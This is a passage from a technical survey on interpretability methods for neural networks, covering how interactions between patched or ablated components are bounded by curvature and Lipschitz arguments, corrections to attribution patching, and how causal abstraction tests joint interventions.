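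As a one-dimensional example, let f(u) = u²/2, whose second derivative is 1 everywhere, and let each patch add 1 to u. Starting from u = 0, the output is 0 with no patch, 0.5 with either patch alone and 2 with both. The single effects are −0.5 each, the joint effect is −2, and the interaction is −1. Starting from u = 5, the corresponding outputs are 12.5, 18 and 24.5. The single effects are −5.5 each, eleven times as large, and the joint effect is −12, but the interaction is still −1. The interaction depends on the sizes of the changes and on the curvature, neither of which can be determined from the single effects.

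For small changes, the Hessian at the clean point can approximate the average. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) proves this for two changed inputs to the same component, and warns that the approximation may fail for larger changes. It also notes that if the second-order term is zero at the clean point, the leading interaction may be of third or higher order. For example, the second derivative of f(u) = u³/6 is 0 at u = 0, but two unit changes from there have an interaction of 8/6 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 1.

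### Many changes at one site

The bound extends to k changes that add at the same place in the stream. Make the changes one at a time. When change i arrives, the stream has already moved by the sum of the earlier changes. By the two-component bound, the effect of change i can differ from its single effect by at most L · ‖δᵢ‖ times the length of that sum, which is at most the total length of the earlier changes. Adding up the steps gives

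|joint effect − sum of single effects| ≤ L · Σ ‖δᵢ‖ · ‖δⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i < j,

where L must now hold at every point that any fractions of the k changes can reach. With ten changes of length 0.3 and L = 0.5, there are 45 pairs and the bound is 0.5 × 45 × 0.09 = 2.025.

The function f(u) = u²/4 has a second derivative of 0.5 and reaches this bound. A step of 0.3 from u = 0 changes the output by 0.0225, so ten such steps made separately change it by 0.225 in total. Made together in the same direction, they change it by 2.25, a difference of 2.025. If the ten changes were at right angles to each other and f curved equally in every direction, they would not interact. The bound depends on the changes only through their lengths, so it is the same in both cases.

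Unlike a cap on each pairwise interaction, the smoothness bound covers interactions of every order, including those among three or more components. It also does not grow without limit when a researcher divides the same change among more components. If the lengths of the changes add up to D, the sum over pairs of the products of their lengths is at most D²/2, so the error is at most L·D²/2 for any number of components. With D = 3 and L = 0.5, this limit is 2.25. Halving every change divides the bound by four, so the bound is most informative for small changes.

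### Thresholds and Lipschitz bounds

A bound based on the Hessian can fail when the later computation has a sharp threshold. Let f(u) = ReLU(u − 1), start at u = 0, and let each of two patches add 1. Either patch alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 1, so the interaction is 1. The second derivative is 0 everywhere except at u = 1, where it does not exist, so a researcher who measured it at the clean point, or anywhere else it exists, would predict no interaction.

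A Lipschitz bound still works here. A function has Lipschitz constant G if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than G·d. Patching component i can then change the output by at most G·‖δᵢ‖, whatever else the researcher has already patched. This is the worst-case marginal effect that the telescoping bound needs, so

|joint effect| ≤ G · (‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₖ‖).

The bound uses the sizes of the changes. In the ReLU example, both sizes are 1 and G = 1, so the bound is 2. The joint effect has size 1. The measured single effects are both 0, and no rule that used only those effects could have given a valid limit.

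The same constant also limits the interaction between two components to 2G times the length of the smaller change. This is because each bracket in the formula for the interaction is at most G·‖δ₁‖ in size, and the same argument works with the components swapped. The smaller of this limit and the Hessian bound applies. Rounding off the ReLU's corner makes the Hessian exist, but its bound can be too large to be useful. If the slope rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, the curvature there is about 100. For two changes of length 1, the Hessian bound on the interaction is then about 100, while the Lipschitz constant gives 2.

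### A component and its bypass

These bounds also apply to the difference between the noising and denoising effects of a single component, which is the component's interaction with its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the four runs in which a component and its bypass are each either clean or corrupted. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream that enters its layer and the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, it is the stream that the MLP reads. In their Proposition 3.1, the interaction is

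Y(both clean) − Y(only component clean) − Y(only bypass clean) + Y(both corrupted).

The noising effect is the first term minus the third, the denoising effect is the second minus the fourth, and the interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. The interaction also equals the total difference between the two prompts minus the separate denoising effects of the component and the bypass, so its sign follows the denoising convention. In their IOI experiments, name mover 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.575 logits and a noising effect of 0.294, so its interaction with the bypass was −2.281.

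Proposition 3.2 applies the Hessian identity to this quantity. If δ_M and δ_B are the differences between the clean and corrupted outputs of the component and the bypass, the interaction is δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and its size is at most ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ times the largest curvature on the parallelogram. The proof requires a twice-differentiable output, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues show for transformers built from softmax, the usual normalisations and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. They also give two conditions under which the interaction is exactly zero, even if the network is not smooth:

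- The change of prompt leaves the component or the bypass unchanged, so δ_M = 0 or δ_B = 0.
- The output is a sum of one function of the component's change and another of the bypass's change. Each function may be nonlinear. A later computation that is affine (linear plus a constant) on the parallelogram is a special case.

The first condition helps explain why the choice of prompts matters so much. Vig and colleagues assumed there was no interaction and found similar noising and denoising effects for attention heads. Their clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word, which keeps both δ_M and δ_B small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head rankings from noising and denoising agree more closely when the prompts are similar.

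Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the dependence on distance with six heads that have different roles in the IOI circuit. They moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. The average interaction grew about linearly with the distance, and it was negative for head 9.9 and positive for head 8.6. The identity implies linear growth here if the average curvature stays roughly constant, because only the component's change varied while the bypass's change stayed fixed. If both changes had shrunk together, it would imply quadratic growth. The experiment does not show how close the interaction comes to the numerical bound.

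### Compiled transformers as test cases

The second condition explains an unusual result on artificial models. Tracr compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Because the program is known, researchers use these models to check whether a circuit-discovery method finds the right components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction with the bypass in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 10⁻⁵ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching the component changed the output.

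Tracr gives every variable of the program a separate set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of the other variables, and an operation takes its input only from the variables that it uses. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of these operations also uses something else that differs between the two prompts, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects of the component and its bypass add. Noising and denoising therefore agree on most compiled models, so a method that ignores this interaction can succeed on them and still fail on a trained language model.

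Even these models can violate the no-interaction assumption when a researcher patches several components. In the earlier chain, where B copies A and only B affects the output, noising and denoising have the same effect on each component, so neither component interacts with its bypass. But A and B interact with each other, because patching B as well as A has no further effect. The interaction is −1 although the whole chain is linear. The curvature bounds do not apply to this pair because the two patches do not add at one site. Patching A already changes B's output, so patching B no longer makes the change it made alone.

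### Attribution patching and its second-order correction

Curvature also limits the accuracy of attribution patching, a common shortcut for measuring single effects that Neel Nanda proposed in 2023. It replaces the separate patched runs with the gradient of the output with respect to each activation, and a single backward pass computes all the gradients. If a patch changes an activation a by δ, the estimated change in the output M is ∇M · δ, which is exact if M is linear between a and a + δ.

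Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the patched activation, so it reflects everything the network computes afterwards. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

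R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |∇M · δ|).

For M(a) = a²/2 with a = 1 and δ = 1, the first-order estimate is 1 and the second-order term is 0.5, so R = 0.5/1 = 0.5 and the true change is 1.5. In general, if α < 1, the relative error of attribution patching lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where α is the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the second-order term.

The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which takes one additional backward pass, whereas computing H in full would be impractical. When the patch is too large for a single expansion, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). The table gives their average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true scores. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

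| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

The correction helps in most cases, but one step made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse, and large errors remain on factual prompts. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with R above 0.3 identified 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, though only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated head 4.11 of the IOI circuit by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

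#### Local and network curvature

Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, which takes less computation to obtain, with the curvature of the whole later network in three model families. The network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting attribution patching with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The constant L in a curvature bound on a joint effect also describes the whole computation after the patches, so we cannot find it by inspecting the patched components one by one.

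Zhang and Wang also tested the bound on the remainder. They measured Hδ at the start, middle and end of each patch, estimated L₃ from the differences, and compared the resulting bound with the actual error after correction. The bound held for 82% of combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 small, where it was typically 3.4 times the actual error, and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B, where it was typically 7.6 times. It would always hold with the true L₃, but three points along one direction can only give an underestimate, so a bound that relies on such an estimate is not guaranteed. In GPT-2 small, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the curvature changes fastest.

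#### The missing cross terms

Zhang and Wang also give a guarantee for a whole set of components. A researcher computes R for each component, applies the second-order correction to those with R of at least τ, and keeps the first-order estimate for the rest. The total of these estimates then differs from the sum of the true single effects by at most

τ · (sum of the sizes of the uncorrected estimates) + (1/6) · Σ L₃,ᵢ‖δᵢ‖³.

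If τ = 0.3 and the uncorrected estimates have a total size of 2, the first part is 0.6. The guarantee covers the sum of single effects, however, and a joint patch can have a different effect. To second order, patching all the components together changes the output by

Σ ∇ᵢM · δᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ,

where the last sum runs over pairs i < j and Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives with respect to components i and j. The correction includes only the terms Hᵢᵢ, which involve one component at a time. Zhang and Wang state that joint patches add the cross terms and that their method leaves them out.

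The product M(u₁, u₂) = u₁u₂ shows how much this can matter. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and each patch raises one input to 2. Each patch alone changes the output from 1 to 2. The first-order estimates are exactly 1, both reliability scores are 0, and the guarantee correctly gives an error of 0 for the sum of the single effects, which is 2. But patching both inputs changes the output from 1 to 4, a change of 3, because the cross term adds 1.

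Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring all the cross terms for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. For changes that add at one site, n products are enough, because a product along one component's change contains its cross terms with all the others. These products would still give only the local interactions, not the remainder. More recent work also focuses on single effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes a method that patches a few components exactly, learns the pattern of errors, and uses it to correct the estimates for other components or prompts.

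### Components in the same block

Heads and MLP layers often feed one another, so their changes do not simply add at one site. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses the simplest case, a head and the MLP that follows it in the same block (one attention step plus one MLP). The interventions, weight-space ablations, edit a component's output weights so it can no longer write in certain directions. For a single component, Khemais proves that this has the same result as removing those directions from its activation and recomputing the rest of the network.

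Let r be the residual stream after the attention step, g(r) the output of the normalisation and MLP together, and η the part of the head's output that the ablation removes. Let Q be the projection onto the part of the MLP's output that its own ablation removes, so Q = 0 leaves the MLP intact and Q = I removes its whole output. A simple additive account keeps the MLP's remaining output at its clean value, but in the real network the MLP responds to the loss of η. The difference is

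Δ = (I − Q)[g(r − η) − g(r)] = (I − Q)[−Dg(r)η − R].

Dg(r) is the Jacobian of g, its matrix of first derivatives. If the curvature of g is at most Λ, the remainder R has size at most Λ‖η‖². The leading term, Dg(r)η, is proportional to the head's change η, so halving η roughly halves Δ. Ablating only the MLP makes Δ zero, but ablating the head usually does not.

Khemais calls Δ an interaction, but it differs from the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. If the output is a linear function of the stream after this block, the latter quantity comes from the other part of the MLP's response, Q[g(r − η) − g(r)]. For example, suppose removing a head lowers the output by 1 directly and by another 0.4 through the MLP, so its single effect is 1.4. If removing the whole MLP lowers the output by 2, removing both lowers it by 3, because the 0.4 is already part of the MLP's contribution. The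 joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is 3 − (1.4 + 2) = −0.4, while Δ is 0 because the MLP has no remaining output to change. In both definitions, the leading term is first-order in the head's change.

Khemais tested the additive account on five small transformers trained on a synthetic recall task, using 39 sets of ablated components. The additive account predicted the network's answer less often when the measured gap between the additive prediction and the real network was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff on the gap separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 sets but did not do so across all 39.

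### Components in different layers

In a second paper, Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, extends the analysis to sets that span several layers. The error of the additive account is exactly a sum of terms, one for each affected layer, plus a cross-layer remainder. For two layers, let H(t₁, t₂) be the output after applying a fraction t₁ of the earlier ablation and t₂ of the later one. The remainder is

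H(1, 1) − H(1, 0) − H(0, 1) + H(0, 0) = ∫∫ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂.

This is the negative of the interaction between the two ablations. It has the same form as the identity for one site, but the mixed derivative can be large even if every layer is linear. In the chain from A to B, H(t₁, t₂) = (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂), so the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere.

On the same small transformers, 18 of the 39 sets affected at least two layers. Across 1,440 measurements, the median size was 0.31 logits for the total of the terms from individual layers, 0.59 for the cross-layer remainder, and 0.30 for the overall error. The individual-layer terms and the remainder often cancelled. For one pair of heads in the first two layers, the terms from individual layers had a median total of 3.85 logits, but the overall error was 0.11. A bound on interactions within each block therefore gives little indication of the net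 error for a set that spans several blocks.

#### A bound on one attention head

To bound the cross-layer remainder, one must limit how strongly the blocks between the two components pass on a change. Khemais derives one of the missing parts, the response of an attention head to a change at a single earlier token j. Let uⱼ be the head's input at that token, pⱼ the attention it gives to the token, vⱼ the value vector it reads there, a its output and q its query vector. W_V and W_K are its value and key matrices, and d_h is the length of its key vectors. Then

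∂a/∂uⱼ = pⱼW_V + pⱼ(vⱼ − a)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ/√d_h.

The first term is the change in the content that the head copies, weighted by its attention. The second term comes from the change in attention, and is larger when the token's value differs more from the head's current output. Replacing each matrix and vector with its norm gives an upper bound on the head's response.

Khemais compared the bound with numerical estimates of the maximum response in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model from Alibaba. The test used 24 random changes at each of twelve sites, which were six heads at two token positions each. The bound held every time, but it was 12 to 111 times the estimated response. A version computed from the weights alone, without measured activations, was typically about 170,000 times too large. Part of this gap may come from the test itself. The model's activations have 1,536 dimensions,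 so random changes are unlikely to point in the direction to which a head is most sensitive, and the true maximum response may be well above the estimates. For the same reason, the absence of violations is mainly evidence against mistakes in the algebra.

#### Why bounds across layers are likely to be loose

The table shows how far each published bound exceeded the corresponding measurement.

| Bound | Tested on | Bound divided by measured value |
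|---|---|---|
| Remainder after second-order correction, L₃ estimated (Zhang and Wang) | GPT-2 small | median 3.4 |
| Same | Gemma-2-2B | median 7.6 |
| Attention response, using activations (Khemais) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 to 111 |
| Curvature of normalisation and MLP (Khemais) | Small synthetic-task transformers | 650 to 2,400 |
| Attention response, using weights only (Khemais) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | median 170,000 |

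A bound across several layers would multiply the limits for all the blocks in between. If each of three blocks contributed an overestimate of 71, the median for the attention bound with activations, the product would be too large by a factor of about 360,000. Norms also ignore direction. Each block's bound assumes the worst possible input change, but the previous block may never produce a change in that direction, and changes that travel by different routes may cancel. The bounds are still products when the network has skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each block. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) derives curvature bounds for such networks, and these multiply factors from each block. It also notes that the contributions to the mixed curvature inside an attention head can vanish or cancel.

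Nobody has yet turned these parts into a useful bound for a deep transformer. Khemais leaves the step across layers open and did not test a chained version. Zhang and Wang state no theorem for several layers, because the mixed derivatives and Jacobian factors can grow with depth. Their Hessian-vector products avoid multiplying these factors by differentiating through the whole network, but they give the curvature at only one point. A guarantee needs a bound on the curvature over the entire region that the patches can reach.

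#### The IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Khemais also measured interactions in the same Qwen model on five pairs of IOI prompts with different names. For each pair, Khemais used a greedy search over 364 heads and MLP layers to choose a circuit of up to six components that, when patched, moved the answer from one name towards the other. One head appeared in all five circuits. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP, and in each of these Khemais set one head and one MLP to zero, separately and together. The interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the total size of the two single effects.

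None of the three pairs lay in a single block, so the results do not test the formula for that case. They do show that components in different layers of a pretrained model can interact appreciably, at least on individual prompts. Setting the whole circuit to zero also gave mixed results, reducing the difference between the two prompts' outputs to 17–40% of its original size for four of the name pairs, but only to 76% for the fifth.

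### Patching and ablation effects do not bound each other

All of these bounds depend on the size of the change, which depends on the replacement value, so a bound for one kind of intervention may give no information about another. Khemais proves this in a purely additive model, where component i contributes βᵢαᵢ(x) to the output on input x. Patching the component with its value from another input x′ changes the output by βᵢ(αᵢ(x′) − αᵢ(x)), while ablating it to zero changes the output by −βᵢαᵢ(x). The first change depends on how much αᵢ differs between the two inputs and the second on its value at x, so either can be large while the other is small.

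For example, suppose that the output on x is −1 and the model's answer depends on whether the output is positive or negative. Several components each contribute −0.5 on x and 1 on x′. Patching any one of them raises the output by 1.5, to 0.5, and changes the answer. Ablating any one of them raises the output by only 0.5, to −0.5, which leaves the answer the same, but ablating three raises it to 0.5 and changes the answer. So a group of components can change an answer that no single ablation changes, even when their effects on the output add exactly, as they do here.

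Khemais found a similar contrast in a trained network on the synthetic task. Patching one MLP layer changed the answer for 85% of prompt pairs, but removing the corresponding directions from its weights left the answer correct on 57% of inputs. A researcher bounding a joint ablation therefore needs the sizes of the changes the ablation itself makes, and cannot substitute the effects of patching from another prompt.

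## How causal abstraction treats interventions on several variables

Causal abstraction, unlike bounds from smoothness, starts with a hypothesis about what the components of a network do. A researcher writes down a small model of the computation, assigns parts of the network to its variables, and checks whether interventions on the network have the results that the small model predicts. If the check succeeds for joint interventions, the researcher can use the small model to compute their effects, including any interactions, without assuming that components contribute independently.

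### A high-level model and its alignment

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of causal abstraction for neural networks. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces some of the mechanisms with constants. A neural network is treated as a low-level causal model whose variables are its activations, and a short algorithm is treated as a high-level causal model.

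Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The high-level model has a variable Y₁ for whether the first pair matches, a variable Y₂ for whether the second pair matches, and an output Z for whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. They wrote the weights of a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm.

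An alignment assigns a separate group of network variables to each high-level variable, with a rule for translating the group's activations into a value. In the equality network, four neurons of the first hidden layer hold Y₁ and the other four hold Y₂. The alignment ignores the later hidden neurons. It also provides two translations: τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the high-level model. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

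τ(state of the network under i) = state of the high-level model under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model with it. In mathematical terms, intervening and translating must commute.

An approximate match also gives a bound. Suppose the network's output is within η of the high-level model's output in every run under consideration. An effect is the difference between the outputs of two runs, so the high-level model predicts it to within 2η. An interaction between two variables involves four runs, so the error is at most 4η. These bounds hold for joint effects of any size, but only if the joint run is one of those runs.

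### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test an alignment with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching whose result is checked against the high-level model's prediction. The researcher runs the network on a base input, sets the neurons aligned with a variable to the values they take on a source input, and makes the same swap in the high-level model. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, for which Y₁ is true, Y₂ is false and the answer is "false". The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, for which Y₁ is false. Swapping in this value makes Y₁ and Y₂ agree, so the high-level model answers "true". If the four neurons carry Y₁, patching them must also change the network's answer to "true".

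The definition allows several sources. Given sources s₁, …, sₖ and disjoint sets of variables X₁, …, Xₖ, the researcher records the value of each Xⱼ on source sⱼ, then fixes all the sets to their recorded values in a single run on the base input. Geiger and colleagues also define two more general forms.

A recursive interchange intervention patches in values recorded from a run that was itself patched. To measure how A affects the output through B alone, a researcher can patch A in a run on the base input, record B, and then rerun the base input with only B set to the recorded value. Path patching is one example.

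A distributed interchange intervention swaps values along directions in activation space instead of the values of individual neurons. The researcher changes coordinates, usually by a rotation, swaps some of the new coordinates, and maps the result back. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two bits after a rotation by 20°, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), patching only the first neuron leaves a state that decodes to about (0.12, 0.68), while swapping the first rotated coordinate gives the intended (0, 1). Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but a learned rotation of a hidden layer revealed the same high-level model.

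Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Formally, it is an average over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. If the base and all the sources are the same input, it is the network's ordinary accuracy at reproducing the high-level model's output.

### Exact abstraction includes joint interventions

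*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) reformulates several versions of the theory in category theory, which makes it easy to compare the interventions each version covers. Constructive abstraction, the standard exact notion, requires a match for interventions on every subset of the high-level model's non-input variables, not just single variables. There are still far fewer of these subsets than sets of individual components. If the seven groups of heads in the IOI circuit were the variables of a high-level model, there would be 127 non-empty sets of groups, compared with about 67 million sets of heads.

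Interchange abstraction is a weaker condition. It also covers joint interventions, in which any number of disjoint subsets each have a separate source, but it only allows values that the network produces on some input. Lorenz and Tull show that it is equivalent to constructive abstraction restricted to such values. It therefore gives no guarantee about many ablations. For example, mean ablation may set a neuron that is always 0 or 1 to 0.5, and a network that passes every interchange test could respond to that value in any way.

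### A network that passes every single swap

A small example shows why tests of one variable at a time are not enough. Let the inputs be two bits, a and b, and let the high-level model copy them into variables A and B and output Y = A + B. The network also has components A and B that copy the bits, but it computes

Y = A + B + (A ⊕ a)(B ⊕ b),

where ⊕ is XOR and the original bits a and b reach the output directly, through the bypass. This takes only a few ReLU neurons. For bits, A ⊕ a equals ReLU(A − a) + ReLU(a − A), and an AND gate computes the product.

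In an ordinary run, A = a and B = b, so the last term is zero and the network adds correctly. The term is also zero when only A is swapped, because B still equals b, and when only B is swapped, because A still equals a. The table shows what happens when the base is (0, 0) and the sources set the swapped variables to 1.

| Variables swapped | High-level model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
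| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 |

Four base inputs, four sources and two variables give 32 single-swap tests, and the network passes all of them. Swapping both variables, with a source chosen for each, gives 64 tests, and the network fails the 16 in which both bits change. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100% for single swaps and 75% for double swaps. The high-level model predicts no interaction between A and B, but in the network the joint effect is −3 and each single effect is −1, so the interaction is −1. Multiplying the last term by 1,000 would make the interaction −1,000 without changing the result of any single-swap test.

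High accuracy on joint tests can also hide a failure. Suppose there are ten bits and the extra term is the product of all ten factors Aᵢ ⊕ aᵢ. Every test that swaps nine or fewer variables then succeeds. When the researcher swaps all ten from random sources, the network fails only if every bit changes, which happens about once in 1,000 tests. The resulting accuracy of about 99.9% does not measure how large the error is in the remaining 0.1%.

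### Zero error on each of two interventions

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) studies abstraction between models with random variables. It measures the error of an abstraction by comparing two probability distributions for the same intervention, one from the low-level model after translation and one from the high-level model. The paper proves that zero error for interventions on X alone and for interventions on Y alone does not imply zero error for interventions on X and Y together.

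The proof uses a low-level variable that the high-level model leaves out. In a simple case, two variables W₁ and W₂ both copy a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if they differ. When only one of them is set, the other still follows the coin, so the outcome is 1 half the time. A high-level model without the coin could treat the outcome as random, with a probability of one half whatever the values of W₁ and W₂. This model is exactly right about each single intervention. But setting both variables removes the coin's influence and fixes the outcome, while the high-level model still predicts one half. In neural networks, effects averaged over many prompts could hide a similar error, since a feature of the prompts that the high-level model omits can have the same role as the coin.

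Testing the links of a chain separately is not sufficient either. Suppose that in the high-level model X affects Y and Y affects Z, while in the low-level model X also affects Z directly. Zennaro and colleagues show that the error can be zero from X to Y and from Y to Z but not from X to Z. They conclude that one cannot evaluate a composed intervention just by evaluating its parts.

### Error over a chosen set of interventions

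Zennaro and colleagues summarise an abstraction by its largest error over an assessment set, a list of interventions and the outcomes to compare. This gives a worst-case guarantee for that set. For the adder with the extra XOR term, the maximum error is 0 if the set contains only single swaps and 1 if it also contains double swaps.

The complete assessment set pairs every non-empty set of high-level variables with every disjoint non-empty set of outcomes. Ten variables give 57,002 such pairs, though many are irrelevant because the intervention cannot affect the outcome. The parental set is much smaller and contains, for each variable, one joint intervention on all its direct causes. It would detect the error in the adder, because A and B are the direct causes of Y, but it would miss the direct effect of X on Z in the chain.

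The choice of intervention set also affects which abstraction looks best. In a simulated lung-cancer model, Zennaro and colleagues selected abstractions by minimising the maximum error over different sets, then tested them on the effect of environmental conditions. The abstraction chosen with a broad set of causal interventions gave cancer probabilities 22 to 28 percentage points away from those of the high-level model, compared with 12 to 18 points for the one chosen with the parental set. Minimising the worst-case error over many interventions can therefore make an abstraction less accurate on the intervention that matters to the researcher.

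#### The interventions researchers test

Geiger and colleagues exhaustively checked joint swaps in their handwritten equality network. Each input has four positions, each filled with one of three shapes, so there are 3⁴, or 81, inputs. Swapping a single variable uses a base and one source, which gives 81², or 6,561, combinations. Swapping both variables from separate sources gives 81³, or 531,441. They confirmed in code that the network matches the algorithm on every combination of both kinds.

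Other tests cover fewer interventions. Geiger and colleagues describe causal mediation analysis as abstraction by a chain of three variables, with only one variable between input and output, so a test cannot intervene on two intermediate variables together. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, define the error over all sets of high-level variables but select the relevant interventions by hand. In all four of their synthetic scenarios, each intervention sets one high-level variable. The low error they report for these single interventions does not extend to combinations. "Jointly" in their title refers to learning one alignment from several experiments.

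#### Errors that add across successive abstractions

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prove a bound that adds errors, but it applies to a sequence of abstractions. If a model M simplifies to M′ and M′ simplifies to M″, the error from M to M″ is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps.

Rischel and Weichwald show that, under some common measures of error, the combined error of two successive simplifications can exceed the sum of their separate errors. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other. For an intervention that turns both to their highest setting, the two steps have KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52.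 They instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The two errors are then 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42. The bound holds because this distance obeys the triangle inequality and processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the distance between them.

Simultaneous interventions have no corresponding rule. In the coin example, the errors for setting W₁ and W₂ separately are both 0, but the Jensen–Shannon distance for setting both is about 0.56. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of each step as a maximum over every subset of high-level variables, so a researcher must know the joint errors within each step before adding the steps' errors together. A researcher who simplifies a circuit first into groups of heads and then into a shorter algorithm could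 use the bound, but would have to test combinations of interventions at both stages.

### Interactions inside and between variables

An alignment changes which interactions a researcher has to consider. Suppose two neurons each store a copy of the same bit and feed an OR gate. If the alignment assigns both to one high-level variable, an interchange intervention always patches them together, so their interaction does not affect the test.

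By contrast, interactions between variables have to be part of the high-level model. Lorenz and Tull discuss an example from earlier work in which 99 people vote on a petition that needs more than 49 votes in favour. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with three group totals. Suppose each group has 17 votes in favour, for a total of 51. If one group's total is lowered to 16, the petition still passes with 50 votes. If two groups' totals are lowered to 16, it fails with 49. Neither change affects the outcome alone, but together they do. The abstraction is still exact, because the high-level model includes the threshold.

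The same example shows a limit of grouping. The high-level model predicts the effect of fixing all 33 votes in a group, but it has no variable that represents just ten of them. Likewise, a successful test of a block of neurons does not bound the effect of patching only part of it.

Chen and colleagues' results on the IOI circuit suggest that grouping heads by function would place many of the OR interactions within groups, but the AND interactions between groups would remain. The high-level model would have to represent these AND interactions, along with the interaction between heads 8.6 and 10.7.

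Merging more components always hides more interactions, but it also loses information. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas point out that a high-level model with one variable and one possible value has zero error by their basic measure but carries no information. They propose other measures that penalise information loss.

Lorenz and Tull introduce a stronger condition, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires each high-level mechanism to correspond to a part of the low-level model that computes the same function from the corresponding inputs. If every mechanism matches on all values of its inputs, one can work through the model in order to show that every joint intervention also matches, without testing each combination. The adder with the XOR term fails this condition because its output depends on a and b as well as on A and B. Transformers make the condition hard to meet because later components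 can read everything that earlier ones have written to the residual stream. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

### Patched states outside the natural distribution

A swap can also put the network into a state that no input produces, even if each inserted value is natural on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable when researchers patch individual coordinates. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from one point and the second from another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough pairs of inputs, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

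The geometry suggests that joint swaps from several sources can land farther from the center than swaps from one source. In a ball of radius r with enough dimensions, replacing k coordinates from k different sources can produce a point r√(k + 1) from the center, which is 3r for eight sources. If all the replaced coordinates come from one source, the distance is at most r√2 for any k. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to report single-source and multiple-source joint tests separately.

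Grant and colleagues also compared natural and patched activations for three common methods: adding the mean difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. With all three methods, the patched activations differed more from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

#### Harmless and harmful divergence

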